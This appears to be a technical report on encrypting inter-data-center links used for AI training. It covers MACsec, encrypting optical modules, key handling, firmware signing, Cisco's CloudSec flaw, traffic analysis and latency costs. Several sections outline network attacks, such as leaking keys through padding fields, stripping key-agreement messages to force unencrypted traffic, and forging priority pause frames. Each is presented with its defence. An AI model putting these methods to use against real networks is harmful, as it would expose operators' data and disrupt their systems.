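China Mobile engineers raised a similar problem in 2025 slides for IEEE 802 Nendica. They argued that MACsec's extra bytes could exceed the interface's capacity and trigger priority flow control, which would slow traffic inside the data center. This is serious on a training network, where a pause on one link can delay many GPUs, but it is mostly avoidable if the router has the module's space requirement in advance.

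Marvell (2026) announced two modules with built-in MACsec on 5 March 2026, calling them the first of their kind.

| Module | DSP | Maximum rate and distance | Other modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLORZ 1600 | Electra | 1.6 Tb/s over 1,000 km | Links of 20 km and 120 km, also at 1.6 Tb/s |
| COLORZ 800, second generation | Libra | 800 Gb/s over 1,000 km | 600 Gb/s over 2,000 km, 400 Gb/s over 3,000 km |

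Both support OIF's formats as well as longer-range ones. At 400 Gb/s, the COLORZ 800 can reach well beyond the roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. At 800 Gb/s, its range falls slightly short of that straight-line distance, and a real fiber route would be longer.

Marvell expected to begin giving customers samples of both modules to test in the second half of 2026. On that schedule, the modules would not yet be carrying much traffic in large networks. Marvell (2026) said that customers would receive samples of another chip, Aquila M, from the first quarter of 2026. Aquila M is for "coherent-lite" links, a simpler kind of coherent link for shorter distances, and Converge Digest describes it as having integrated MACsec.

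Marvell is also working with other companies to make their switches, routers and modules compatible with its encryption. It forecasts that pluggable modules will make up about 85% of the ports shipped for scale-across networks by 2030. If that is roughly right, transponders will protect only a small share of new links, and most operators will have to choose between encrypting in the router and encrypting in the module.

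### Protecting keys inside a module

A module that encrypts traffic has to hold a secret key. The two ends can agree on keys in several ways, but if the routers do it, each router then has to send the key to its module. A natural way to do this is through the module's management interface, which the router uses to read measurements and change settings. OIF publishes a common specification for this interface, CMIS, and released version 5.4 in June 2026.

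If the router sends the key over this interface unencrypted, anyone who can monitor the interface can copy it. The training data are also unencrypted on the connector between the router and the module, but copying them means moving hundreds of gigabits a second out of the building. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so an intruder could send it out in one short message, and an accomplice tapping the fiber could then decrypt the traffic until the key changed.

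A safer method is for the router to encrypt the traffic key before sending it to the module. The module needs a private key that never leaves the chip, and the router needs a certificate that links the matching public key to that module. The router and module use these to set up a protected channel, and the router sends the traffic key through it. The module should keep the traffic key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so that nobody can recover it from a module that has been unplugged or sent for repair.

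Alternatively, the module can agree on keys directly with the module at the other site, so the traffic key never has to pass through the router. The module then needs a good source of random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them may be able to work out the key. According to several publications that ETSI cites, software alone is an inadequate source. The module should therefore have a hardware source of randomness, such as electrical noise in the chip.

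#### Firmware

A malicious version of a module's firmware, the software that controls its chips, could leak the key without interrupting the link. The unused fields in the ZR frames would make the leak easy to hide. If the firmware can write to the pad field of a 400ZR frame, it could put the key there. The field has room for seven copies, and the module sends about 153,000 frames every second. The receiver at the other site ignores the field, but an eavesdropper on the fiber could read it because the scrambling and error correction are public.

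The main protection is for the maker to digitally sign each firmware version and for the chip to run only versions with a valid signature. The chip should also block a return to old versions with known flaws, since their signatures are still valid. Marvell says its MACsec hardware provides a root of trust, a part of the chip that other security checks depend on, for managing keys and securing the boot process. These checks protect against outsiders who alter the firmware, but not against a maker that signs a malicious version or an attacker who steals its signing key.

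Firmware updates are harder to manage when an operator buys modules and routers from several companies. In September 2025, OIF reported that it had started a project to define a common package for module firmware and the information a router needs about it, and to write a guide for developers. A common update process could help an operator fix a security flaw quickly across thousands of modules. It would also attract attackers, because one compromised update system could reach all of them.

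#### Substitution

Modules are easy to replace, which is Marvell's main argument for them, but an intruder or someone in the supply chain can replace them too. A substitute module could look normal, carry traffic at full speed and use a key the attacker already knows. Checking the serial number isn't enough, because an attacker can copy it.

The router can instead check the module's identity by sending it a random number, which the module signs with its private key. The router then checks the signature against the certificate of the module that the operator bought. An attacker who copied the serial number would still need the private key inside the original chip. ETSI's specification similarly uses a "root identity" for each device, confirmed by a certificate. It also recommends encrypting all transmissions between optical transport devices and recording the algorithm, mode and endpoints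 of each encrypted connection.

A repair mistake can have the same effect as an attack. Suppose an encrypting module fails and a technician replaces it with a spare ZR module that lacks encryption. If the equipment at both ends allows unencrypted traffic when encryption is unavailable, the link comes back up and the training run continues, but anyone who taps the fiber can read the data. The operator can prevent this by configuring both ends to refuse unencrypted traffic, although the outage will then last until someone finds an encrypting module.

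These risks are smaller when the router does the encryption, because the module never has the key. The operator must trust the router's maker and protect the router's firmware in every arrangement, since the router always handles readable data, so encrypting in the module adds another device to trust. That may still be worthwhile for an operator whose routers lack MACsec, since the traffic would otherwise leave the building unencrypted.

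### Encrypting the light itself

All the methods above encrypt bits before the transmitter turns them into light. Researchers have also tried to hide the data by changing the light itself. These systems need special optical equipment or signal processing at both ends, and a receiver without the secret cannot recover the symbols correctly.

One method uses chaotic lasers, whose output fluctuates seemingly at random. The sender hides a small data signal in the fluctuations. A closely matched laser at the receiver locks on to the incoming light and reproduces the fluctuations without the data. Subtracting this laser's output from the received signal leaves the data. *Chaos-based communications at high bit rates using commercial fibre-optic links* (2005), by Argyris and colleagues, reports using this method at about 1 Gb/s over 120 km of installed fiber in Athens. The longest 400ZR links cover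 the same distance at about 400 times the rate.

In chaos-based optical encryption, the secret is partly the physical construction of the laser, which is hard to change and evaluate. Chan, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Encryption in Phase Space for Coherent Optical Communications*, note that attackers can sometimes identify the time delay used to generate the chaos, which helps them reproduce the signal. The researchers add that statistical analysis can defeat some methods of hiding a signal in optical noise.

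Their own method shifts the phase of each symbol by an amount that depends on a shared secret. If a symbol has a phase of 45 degrees and the secret gives a shift of 137 degrees, the light leaves the sender with a phase of 182 degrees. The receiver generates the same shift from the secret, subtracts it and recovers 45 degrees. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the shift can't tell which symbol the sender meant. If the phase carries all the data, about half of the eavesdropper's decoded bits will be wrong, which is no better than guessing.

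Shifting the phase doesn't change the amplitude, however, and 400ZR uses both to carry data. Of its 16 symbols, four have a low amplitude, eight a medium one and four a high one. Without noise, an eavesdropper who measured only the amplitude would learn an average of 1.5 of the four bits in each symbol. Chan and colleagues also found that this type of signal leaks some information, while signals that use only the phase leak almost none.

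They call the method quantum encryption because quantum mechanics limits how accurately anyone can measure the phase of weak light. On an ordinary link, this limit alone gives little protection. If a tap takes 1% of the light from a 1 mW channel, the eavesdropper receives about 1,300 photons per symbol at the 400ZR symbol rate. The resulting phase uncertainty is only about one degree, although Chan and colleagues expect it to matter more for signals with very closely spaced symbols. Most of the secrecy therefore comes from the sequence of phase shifts, which an ordinary digital algorithm generates from the shared secret. If that algorithm is weak, an attacker can record the light and try to work out the sequence later.

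The name of a method doesn't always show which kind it is. Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2018), in *Chaotic Encryption for 10-Gb Ethernet Optical Links*, used chaos to encrypt bits, not light. Their circuit repeatedly applies a simple formula to a number *x* between 0 and 1:

*x* becomes *x*/*γ* if *x* ≤ *γ*, and (1 − *x*)/(1 − *γ*) otherwise

*γ* is part of the key. A tiny change in the starting value soon produces a completely different series of numbers, and the circuit uses their last digits as a keystream. But a chip stores each number with limited digits, so the series eventually repeats. To delay the repetition, Pérez-Resa and colleagues mixed in bits from a second generator.

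The system ran on a programmable chip and encrypted 10 Gb/s Ethernet over multimode fiber, which is used for short links. It encrypted the gaps along with the data, which hid the traffic pattern without using extra bandwidth. The keystream was also run through NIST's statistical tests, which can reveal obvious patterns. However, a keystream can pass these tests and still be predictable to someone who understands how it was made.

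Operators have little reason to use either kind of chaotic system when AES-GCM already runs at the speed of their links. Cryptographers have studied AES publicly for decades, and GCM's tag detects tampering, which phase scrambling alone does not. Digital encryption also works better on long routes. A regenerator can pass on encrypted bits without the key, but it generally has to unscramble phase-scrambled symbols before it can recover the bits, so the operator would need to keep a copy of the secret in a remote hut. FIPS 140-3 certification also requires approved algorithms, which include AES but not chaotic lasers or phase scrambling.

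## MACsec on long-distance links

An operator that encrypts in its routers will most likely use MACsec, a standard first published in 2006. According to IEEE's *802.1AE*, later amendments added 256-bit keys in 2011, longer packet numbers in 2013, devices for encrypting across carrier networks in 2017 and protection against traffic analysis in 2023. The last three address problems that get worse with high speed, long distance or other companies' equipment along the route.

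### One frame, before and after

Suppose a router at site A sends the router at site B a frame with 4,096 bytes of gradients. The frame begins with the addresses of the two router ports, followed by a type field that identifies the kind of data being carried. It ends with a checksum. MACsec leaves the addresses in place, inserts a security tag after them, encrypts the type field and the payload with AES-GCM, and adds an authentication tag. The router then computes a new checksum for the longer frame.

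| Field | Size | Encrypted | Authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 bytes | No | Yes |
| Security tag | 8 or 16 bytes | No | Yes |
| Original type field and payload | 4,098 bytes in this example | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | No | It is the check value |
| Ethernet checksum | 4 bytes | No | No |

The security tag contains a two-bit key number, a 32-bit packet number and a code that marks the frame as MACsec. The key number lets the sender change keys without stopping. On a 100 km link, half a millisecond of traffic is still in the fiber when the sender switches, and the receiver can decrypt those frames because each one carries the number of its key. The 16-byte version of the tag adds an identifier for the sender, which a link between only two routers doesn't need.

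MACsec's optional confidentiality offset leaves the first 30 or 50 bytes of a frame's data unencrypted, although the authentication tag still covers them. In an ordinary IPv4 packet, the first 30 bytes hold the type field, the IP header and the eight bytes after it, so an eavesdropper could see which servers were communicating. Cisco (2025) uses an offset of 30 in a sample policy in its configuration guide for 8000-series routers. An operator that copies this policy for a training link exposes the servers' IP addresses, and should set the offset to zero instead.

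### Packet numbers and replayed frames

The packet number starts at 1 for each new key and rises by one with every frame. It is part of the initialization vector, which must never repeat under the same key. The two routers normally use the same key in both directions, so the vector also includes a value that identifies the sender. Otherwise, frame 1 from site A and frame 1 from site B would be encrypted with the same keystream.

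The packet number also protects against replay. An attacker who records a valid frame and sends it again doesn't need the key, because the frame already has a correct tag. The receiver therefore keeps track of the highest packet number it has accepted and rejects frames that are too far behind. With a replay window of 64 and a highest number of 1,000, it accepts a late frame 940 but discards frame 500. It checks only this lower limit, so an attacker could still send a second copy of frame 940. A window of zero prevents this by accepting frames only in order, which is practical on a dedicated fiber because frames can't arrive out of order.

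The receiver can't use packet numbers to detect a delay that affects every frame equally. An attacker who cut the fiber and inserted equipment could hold all the traffic for several seconds, then release it in the right order. As a separate defense against this, the MACsec sender regularly tells the receiver the lowest packet number it should still accept. With this option enabled, Cisco's 8000-series routers reject frames more than two seconds late.

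### When the counter runs out

A 32-bit counter can number about 4.3 billion frames. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and it takes up 84 bytes on the line with its preamble and the gap before the next frame. With 32 bytes of MACsec fields, that makes 116 bytes, or 928 bits. At 400 Gb/s, the counter lasts

2<sup>32</sup> × 928 / (400 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10 seconds

A frame with a 4,096-byte payload takes 4,166 bytes on the line, so the same counter lasts almost six minutes, and less on faster links.

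| Link speed | Smallest frames | Frames with 4,096-byte payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 400 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 800 Gb/s | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 2.5 seconds | 1.5 minutes |

The two routers have to agree on a new key before the counter reaches its limit. Otherwise the sender must stop transmitting, because reusing a packet number would reuse the keystream. IEEE's *P802.1AEbw* (2012), the request that led to longer counters, put the time to reach the limit at about 9 seconds at 400 Gb/s, which matches the shorter security tag. The request was partly a response to concern that hardware would struggle to change keys so often. Routers also suspend key agreement while they install new software, and a link that needs a new key every few seconds would reach the limit before the installation finished.

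The 2013 amendment extended the packet number to 64 bits, enough to last more than 1,300 years at 400 Gb/s even with the smallest frames. The sender transmits only the lower 32 bits to keep the frame format unchanged, and the receiver works out the upper 32 from the frames it has already received.

Seaman's *The XPN recovery algorithm* explains how the receiver works out a frame's full number when the frame carries only the lower part. In a decimal version, the sender would send only the last two digits. If the lowest number the receiver still accepts is 397 and a frame marked 02 arrives, the receiver takes it to be 402, since 302 would be too old. A wrong guess gives the wrong initialization vector, so the frame fails the tag check. The receiver guesses wrong only if it misses at least a billion frames in a row, or about 90 seconds of 4,096-byte payloads at 400 Gb/s. Every later frame would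 then fail too, until the sender supplied the missing upper bits in a key agreement message.

### Crossing a carrier's network

An operator can use MACsec on its own fiber much as it would inside a building. Using it over a carrier's Ethernet service is harder because the carrier's switches forward the frames and may need to read a field that MACsec encrypts. This is often the VLAN tag, a short label that assigns a frame to one of several virtual networks. A customer with one connection to the carrier can use a different VLAN tag for each distant site.

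WAN MACsec solves this by placing the security tag after the VLAN tag, which leaves the VLAN tag readable. Someone who taps the fiber can see how many virtual links there are and how much traffic each one carries. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) points out that implementations can also leave the VLAN tag unauthenticated, which allows the carrier to change it. An attacker could change it too and send frames to the wrong site, but a router there with a different key would reject them.

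MACsec's key agreement messages normally go to a special group address and have their own type number. A carrier switch may recognize these and discard the messages, or process them as if they were addressed to the switch, which prevents the two ends from agreeing on a key. WAN MACsec therefore lets the operator choose a different address and type number.

Cisco (2022) tested MACsec with the data center company Equinix over a 10 Gb/s connection between routers in Miami and Ashburn, Virginia. Equinix's VLAN-based service drops the standard key messages, so the routers could set up encryption only after the testers changed the settings for those messages. Equinix also sells a private-line service between two fixed ports, which passes the standard messages but blocks Ethernet pause frames. At the time, its connections went up to 10 Gb/s. That is far too slow to exchange gradients at every step,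 but enough for a training run like Google DeepMind's across four regions, which used links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

Carriers may also deliver frames out of order when they divide traffic among parallel links. They usually keep related packets on the same link by reading the headers inside each frame, but encryption hides those headers. An operator can accept more reordering by enlarging the replay window, but Cisco's 8000-series routers allow at most 1,024 frames, or about 85 microseconds of 4,096-byte payloads at 400 Gb/s. If a carrier split a full-speed link between two routes whose lengths differed by more than about 17 km, the distance light travels in fiber in that time, the receiver would discard valid frames. This limit comes from the router, since the standard's algorithm for 64-bit packet numbers allows a window of about a billion frames.

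A carrier that sends urgent frames ahead of others causes a similar problem. The 2017 amendment deals with this by letting the sender number the frames in each priority separately, so the receiver can enforce strict order within each one. Cisco's routers don't support the two-second delay check when they use MACsec on separate VLANs, a configuration that many carrier services require.

### Routers that decrypt the traffic

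A carrier's switch can forward a MACsec frame without decrypting it, but a router must decrypt it to read the IP address. So, as with FlexOsec, every router on the path holds the data in readable form and needs keys for the links on both sides.

Bidgoli and colleagues describe how traffic could leak from a router after MACsec decrypts it. Many routers can copy the traffic on one port to another port so that engineers can troubleshoot. An intruder who controls a router, or an employee who makes a mistake, could copy the decrypted traffic to an unprotected port while MACsec on the fiber keeps working normally. A direct link between two border routers avoids this risk, which is greatest when an intermediate router is in a building that the training operator doesn't control.

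IPsec and other encrypted tunnels avoid decrypting traffic between their two ends. In tunnel mode, IPsec encrypts an entire IP packet and adds a new IP header with the addresses of the tunnel's ends, so any router can forward the packet without a key. If the tunnel starts in a server, the data center's own switches can't read the traffic either. IPsec has similar counters to MACsec, including a 64-bit version that transmits only 32 bits, and it also leaves packet sizes and timing visible. It generally adds more bytes to each packet than MACsec.

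Bidgoli and colleagues propose getting the same benefit from the MACsec circuits that many router chips already have. They would put the security tag after the IP header, or after the MPLS labels that carriers use for forwarding. Routers along the way could then read and change this forwarding information without keys, which only the two ends would have. They report that most of the changes already work in existing networks, but the proposal departs from the current standard in several ways. For example, the authentication tag could no longer cover the Ethernet addresses, because each router replaces them.

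Packet numbers are the hardest part. An operator may spread one traffic flow over several ports, each with its own encryption circuit. As with FlexOsec's parallel instances, circuits that share a key and use the same packet numbers would repeat the keystream. Training networks spread their traffic widely, so this would happen often. Bidgoli and colleagues suggest changing the packet-number field but acknowledge that this might be difficult.

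### The CloudSec flaw

An encrypted tunnel can appear to work and still fail to protect data. Cisco's CloudSec encrypted traffic between switches at different sites so that the network between them didn't have to. On 5 July 2023, Cisco disclosed that an attacker between the sites could intercept this traffic, break the encryption, and read or modify the data.

The flaw affected Nexus 9000 switches that ran release 14.0 or later in ACI mode (Cisco's centrally managed configuration), belonged to a multi-site network and had CloudSec turned on. CloudSec ran only on the Nexus 9332C and 9364C fixed switches and on Nexus 9500 switches with an N9K-X9736C-FX line card. Nexus 9000 switches in standalone mode were not vulnerable.

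Cisco attributed the flaw to how CloudSec implemented its ciphers but gave no technical details. Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-20185* (2023) lists the flaw under two standard categories of weakness, inadequate encryption strength and insufficiently random values. A predictable key or a repeated initialization vector would fit the second category, but so would other mistakes. The vulnerability scored 7.4 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed no password, but needed access to the route and the skill for a difficult attack.

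There was no workaround, and Cisco said it would not release a software fix. It advised customers to disable CloudSec and ask its support staff about alternatives, such as encrypting the underlying connections between sites. It also said the affected switches had no other way to encrypt all the traffic between sites. Customers who followed the advice without adding other equipment would therefore send their data unencrypted. This would protect them less from a casual eavesdropper than weak encryption would, but the operator would know that the link was unprotected.

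Cisco found the problem in its own security testing and knew of no malicious use. In an update on 24 April 2026, it announced that it had removed the feature from its software. If the attack works on stored data, as the description of intercepting traffic and then analyzing it suggests, an eavesdropper could still decrypt traffic recorded before CloudSec was turned off.

### Settings that allow unencrypted traffic

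If two routers fail to agree on a MACsec key, they can either block traffic or send it unencrypted. Cisco calls the first policy "must-secure" and the second "should-secure". Must-secure is the default on its 8000-series routers, but several sample configurations in its guide use should-secure, which permits unencrypted traffic until the routers agree on a key.

A should-secure policy helps when an operator adds MACsec to a working network, because the link stays up while engineers configure the second router. Leaving it in place afterwards is dangerous. On the Equinix service that dropped key messages, for instance, routers with the standard addresses and a should-secure policy would pass traffic normally but never encrypt it.

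Someone could also cause the same failure deliberately. Key messages have a recognizable type number, so an attacker with equipment on the fiber could discard them and let everything else through. If they did this while a should-secure link was starting up, the routers would send the data unencrypted. With must-secure, the same attack would stop the link, and the operator would notice.

Under must-secure, a mistake with keys can halt a training run. If the active key expires without a replacement, the encrypted session ends and traffic stops. Cisco recommends activating each new key at least a minute before the old one expires and configuring a separate fallback key that doesn't expire. Operators can also monitor the router's encryption status, because a working data connection doesn't prove that encryption is on.

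Even under must-secure, an operator can exempt certain kinds of message, such as those of LLDP, the protocol routers use to identify themselves to their neighbors. Unencrypted LLDP messages make faults easier to diagnose, but an eavesdropper can also use them to learn what equipment is at each end. Cisco strongly advises against exempting LLDP unless maintenance requires it.

### What an observer can still learn

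Even when MACsec works correctly, someone who taps the fiber can see the addresses, size and timing of every frame. In draft text for the privacy amendment, IEEE warns that these can identify applications, and that the amount of data alone may be important information. On a link between two routers, the Ethernet addresses reveal little because they belong to the router ports, not the GPUs. Size and timing reveal more because training traffic is so regular.

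MACsec doesn't encrypt the packet number, which makes the traffic easier to measure. An observer can read the number on one frame before a burst of gradients and one frame after it, and subtract, without recording the whole burst. If the number has risen by 12 million and the frames have 4,096-byte payloads, the link carried about 49 GB.

An observer who guessed that 40 similar links carried equal shares of the exchange would estimate a total of about 2 TB. At 2 bytes per gradient, that suggests a model with a trillion parameters. The estimate could be badly wrong if the operator compresses its gradients or also sends weights. A long gap between bursts might indicate a failure, and a large transfer after it might be a checkpoint.

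This information is worth much less than the weights, and a competitor might learn some of it from public statements or power consumption. It could still help an eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later, because they could store only the transfers that looked like checkpoints instead of petabytes a day.

### Hiding frame sizes and timing

The 2023 amendment, 802.1AEdk, addresses these leaks by putting the original frames inside other frames before MACsec encrypts them. According to IEEE's *802.1AEdk*, the sender gets better privacy in exchange for lower efficiency and more delay. Seaman (2022) writes in *MAC Privacy protection* that the intended users face determined, well-resourced adversaries and mostly have fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth. A training operator with its own fiber fits that description.

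The simpler of the two methods, a Privacy Frame, wraps one frame, hides its addresses and can add padding to disguise its size. It adds little delay, but an observer can still see when the operator sends something. A Privacy Channel sends frames of a fixed size at regular intervals, whether or not there is any data to send. It can combine several small frames or split a large one to fill the space. IEEE (2022), in a briefing on the amendment, says this hides the complete outward appearance of the traffic but adds some delay.

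The delay depends on the channel's capacity. For example, if a 400 Gb/s link carries gradients at full speed for one second of each five-second step, a 200 Gb/s Privacy Channel would need two seconds to send the same data. If the GPUs had to wait for it, each step would take six seconds. A channel that used the whole link would avoid most of this delay, and on a dedicated fiber the extra padding would only fill capacity that nobody else could use. The result would be close to what FlexOsec provides by encrypting the entire stream.

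Availability is a bigger obstacle. Cisco's 2025 guide for its 8000-series routers has no chapter on privacy protection. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux* describes a project to implement the amendment in the Linux kernel. That could help with slower links between servers, but a border router would need the feature in hardware to use it at 400 Gb/s.

### Forged pause messages

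Priority flow control (PFC) pause messages are exposed in a different way. Many AI and cloud networks need these messages because they use RoCEv2, a protocol that lets a network card read or write another machine's memory directly but works poorly when the network drops packets. According to IEEE, RoCEv2 is widely used between data centers as well as inside them.

The existing standard shows PFC frames bypassing MACsec, so they are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker who inserted equipment into the fiber could forge them. Each frame can pause any of eight traffic priorities for up to 65,535 units, where a unit is the time it takes to send 512 bits, so the longest pause at 400 Gb/s is about 84 microseconds. To stop a priority completely, the attacker would need to send about 12,000 forged frames per second, which would use only 0.002% of the link's capacity.

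*Priority-based Flow Control* (Seaman, 2024) notes that an attacker's interference can be harder to detect than a link failure. An attacker could send a tenth of the frames needed to pause traffic continuously, which would pause it about 10% of the time and make the link look congested. They could also discard genuine PFC frames, causing the receiver to run out of memory and lose packets.

A pause can also slow traffic that never uses the affected link. Suppose a router at site A sends data to sites B and C, and an attacker pauses the link to B. Data for B fills the router's memory, so the router sends pause frames to the switches behind it. PFC pauses traffic by priority, regardless of destination, so those switches also stop sending data for C. If several paused links form a loop, they can keep one another paused indefinitely, unless a switch discards frames that have waited too long.

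Cheng and Wang cited unprotected control frames as a reason to encrypt Ethernet's physical layer instead of using MACsec. Their list includes LLDP, which overstates the problem, since Cisco's routers encrypt LLDP by default. PFC is a better example, but the rules for it are unclear. According to IEEE slides from 2021, one diagram in the standard shows PFC without encryption, while other parts refer to a setting that controls whether PFC bypasses MACsec. If two manufacturers interpreted this differently, one router could send an encrypted pause message that the other didn't recognize.

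The remedy is a planned amendment called 802.1Qdt. In Seaman's proposed text, the router passes each PFC frame through MACsec as if it were data. The receiver checks the tag and decrypts the frame before acting on it, so a forged pause fails the check. This adds a little delay, so the receiver needs slightly more spare memory. Under the amendment, routers would also measure a link's round-trip time and calculate the necessary memory automatically, which operators currently do by hand.

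PFC needs separate treatment on a carrier's network because it works only between neighboring devices. Every standard Ethernet switch discards frames sent to the PFC address, so if two data centers protected a PFC frame with the key they share, the carrier's first switch would discard it without being able to read it. Each data center would instead need a separate MACsec connection to the nearest carrier switch, which would also have to support PFC. PFC also interferes with Privacy Channels, because pause messages sent outside the channel can reveal how busy the link really is.

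IEEE's *P802.1Qdt*, a March 2026 request to extend the amendment project by three years, describes the draft as 40% stable and gives March 2029 as the expected date for submitting it for final approval. An operator that needs protection sooner can encrypt the transport frame with FlexOsec, which covers the whole Ethernet stream, including PFC frames.

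## What encryption costs in delay and bandwidth

Dedicated encryption circuits usually delay data by a fraction of a microsecond, and some methods also take up a little of the link's bandwidth. The delay is tiny compared with the time light takes to travel through the fiber between data centers. The lost bandwidth can slow a training run more than the delay does, and a badly handled key change can be worse than either.

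### Delay on links of 10, 100 and 1,100 km

Light takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of ordinary glass fiber, so a 100 km link has a one-way delay of about 490 microseconds, not counting delay from equipment. Light takes about 5.4 milliseconds to travel 1,100 km, roughly the distance between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites.

Error correction adds delay because the decoder must collect a block of data before repairing it. An OpenZR+ white paper on the website of Ascent Optics (2023), which sells optical modules, gives a combined delay of less than 3 microseconds for the encoder and decoder. The table below allows 1 microsecond for switching at each site. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same delay inside a data center.

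The MACsec figure comes from Parkholm (2024), *Impact of MACsec on Ethernet Traffic Latency*. Parkholm, an engineer at the equipment maker Ericsson, simulated each clock cycle of an existing chip as it handled 100 frames of 1,500 bytes at 25 Gb/s. Encryption and decryption together took at most 212.5 nanoseconds, and results for other chips were similar or lower.

| One-way delay in microseconds | 10 km | 100 km | 1,100 km |
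|---|---|---|---|
| Light in glass | 49 | 490 | 5,390 |
| Error correction (upper limit) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Switching at both sites (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MACsec at both ends | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 54.2 | 495.2 | 5,395.2 |
| MACsec's share of the total | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

The cable's route affects delay far more than MACsec does. If the fiber between Atlanta and Wisconsin were 10% longer than the straight line, the extra length would add about 540 microseconds, over 2,500 times the delay from MACsec.

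### Measurements and vendors' claims

Encryption hardware always adds some delay, even when it is advertised as "zero-latency", as Adva Network Security's layer 1 encryption is. Most published figures for hardware are small, though. Microsemi specified less than 180 nanoseconds for its OTN encryption chip. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which describes a design for a programmable network card, reports that the card's AES circuit takes 10 clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds.

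IPsec is reputed to add much more delay. Microsemi's paper gives figures of 125 milliseconds for small packets and almost 350 milliseconds for large ones, citing a 2013 paper in which the security company SafeNet promoted layer 2 encryption. These figures are hard to believe for fast hardware. In 350 milliseconds, light travels 71,000 km through fiber, and an encryptor running at 100 Gb/s would have to store more than 4 GB of delayed data. The figures may describe slow equipment, or someone may have confused milliseconds with microseconds.

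| Method | Delay | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, both ends | Up to 212.5 ns | Parkholm | Vendor's simulation of a real chip |
| OTN payload encryption | Under 180 ns | Microsemi | Vendor's specification |
| AES in a network card | 25 ns | *RoCE BALBOA* | Researchers' result for the AES circuit alone |
| IPsec | 125 to 350 ms | Microsemi | Another vendor's 2013 figures |

Throughput is a more serious problem for IPsec. Alia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *100 Gbps Quantum-safe IPsec VPN Tunnels over 46 km Deployed Fiber*, tested IPsec between two JPMorgan Chase data centers in Singapore. One encrypted tunnel carried about 80 Gb/s in a 24-hour test, and twelve tunnels together carried 99.6 Gb/s. They did not report the delay. Their test packets averaged about 8,200 bytes, which favors IPsec because it does much of its work once per packet.

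That is fast enough for a low-bandwidth training method but far below the capacity of a large border router. Cisco, which sells both kinds of encryption, says IPsec reaches its limit well below the router's total capacity, while MACsec runs at the full speed of the port. Microsoft also reports no loss of performance from MACsec on the routers it uses for customers' private connections to its cloud.

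### Waiting for the authentication tag

A receiver can check a frame's authentication tag only after the whole frame has arrived. Passing on the data before the check could let a forged frame reach the next device, so a receiver designed to prevent this holds the data until the check is done.

At 400 Gb/s, a 4,096-byte frame takes about 82 nanoseconds to arrive, and a 9,600-byte frame takes 192. Keysight (2021), a test equipment maker, found that encryption delayed very large frames more than smaller ones on all three MACsec devices it tested. The devices would show this pattern if they held each frame until all of it had arrived, but Keysight didn't report the size of the delay or its cause.

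The MACsec standard used to limit delay to the time needed to send one very large frame and four of the smallest, which left little room for this wait. In 2021 slides for the IEEE, Dubrawski calculated that the limit fell from 81 microseconds at 1 Gb/s to 202 nanoseconds at 400 Gb/s, and proposed dropping it. Fast chips handle data in wide parallel blocks, which need their own buffers. A maker could meet the limit by releasing frames before checking them, or by moving the buffer to another part of the device, though moving it would not make the data arrive sooner.

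Parkholm's result seems to leave out the wait for a whole frame. At 25 Gb/s, a 1,500-byte frame takes 480 nanoseconds to arrive, more than twice the delay in the simulation. Either the chip began forwarding the frame before all of it had arrived, or timing started after it had arrived. At 400 Gb/s, the wait for a 4,096-byte frame is 82 nanoseconds. Adding it raises MACsec's delay to about 0.3 microseconds, which barely changes the budget.

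Transport frames take longer to arrive. The 15,232-byte payload of an older OTN frame takes 1.2 microseconds to arrive at 100 Gb/s, so Microsemi's figure of 180 nanoseconds can't include holding the frame until the receiver has checked its tag. A FlexO frame contains about 658,000 bits, and each FlexO instance runs at a little over 100 Gb/s. If FlexOsec uses one tag per frame, a receiver that holds the frame until it has checked the tag adds about 6 microseconds of delay.

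This may explain why a participant in the IEEE's January 2026 discussion put the delay of existing encryption equipment at the equivalent of 1.2 km of fiber, which is also about 6 microseconds. The minutes don't include a source for the number, so the match could be a coincidence.

In their presentation at that meeting, Cheng and Wang called the delay from tag checking negligible because the fiber alone takes more than 100 microseconds. Holding a 4,096-byte MACsec frame at 400 Gb/s adds less than 0.1% to that. But they were proposing to encrypt FlexO frames, and holding one of those for 6 microseconds would add 6% to the delay of a 100-microsecond link, or 1.2% to that of a 100 km link. An operator could easily accept this, though it is about 70 times the delay for the MACsec frame.

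### The same delay inside a building

Inside a data center, 20 meters of fiber adds about 0.1 microseconds, so encryption accounts for a much larger share of the total delay than it does between data centers. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) measured a delay of 0.74 microseconds for RDMA, in which one machine accesses another's memory directly. MACsec on one link would increase that delay by 29%.

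The delay also accumulates, because each switch has to decrypt a MACsec frame and encrypt it again. In a cluster with three tiers of switches, a message between distant GPUs can cross five switches and six links. MACsec on all six would add about 1.3 microseconds. This would noticeably slow a GPU that exchanges many small messages with others in the same building, but on a link to another city it would be negligible compared with the other delays.

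In their earlier work on AI data centers, Cheng and colleagues listed low delay as a requirement for links inside a building but not between buildings. They expected their first design, which had no tag, to take tens of nanoseconds. An academic test of a similar idea, on a programmable chip at 1 Gb/s, was slower. *Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links* (2024) reports 192 nanoseconds at the sender and about the same at the receiver.

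### The bandwidth MACsec uses

MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, or 24 with the shorter security tag, and these bytes take up a larger share of the bandwidth when frames are small. The table includes the Ethernet header, checksum, preamble and gap between frames.

| Frame | Bytes on the line without MACsec | With 32 more bytes | Extra capacity for 32 bytes | Extra capacity for 24 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
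| Smallest frame (64 bytes) | 84 | 116 | 38% | 29% |
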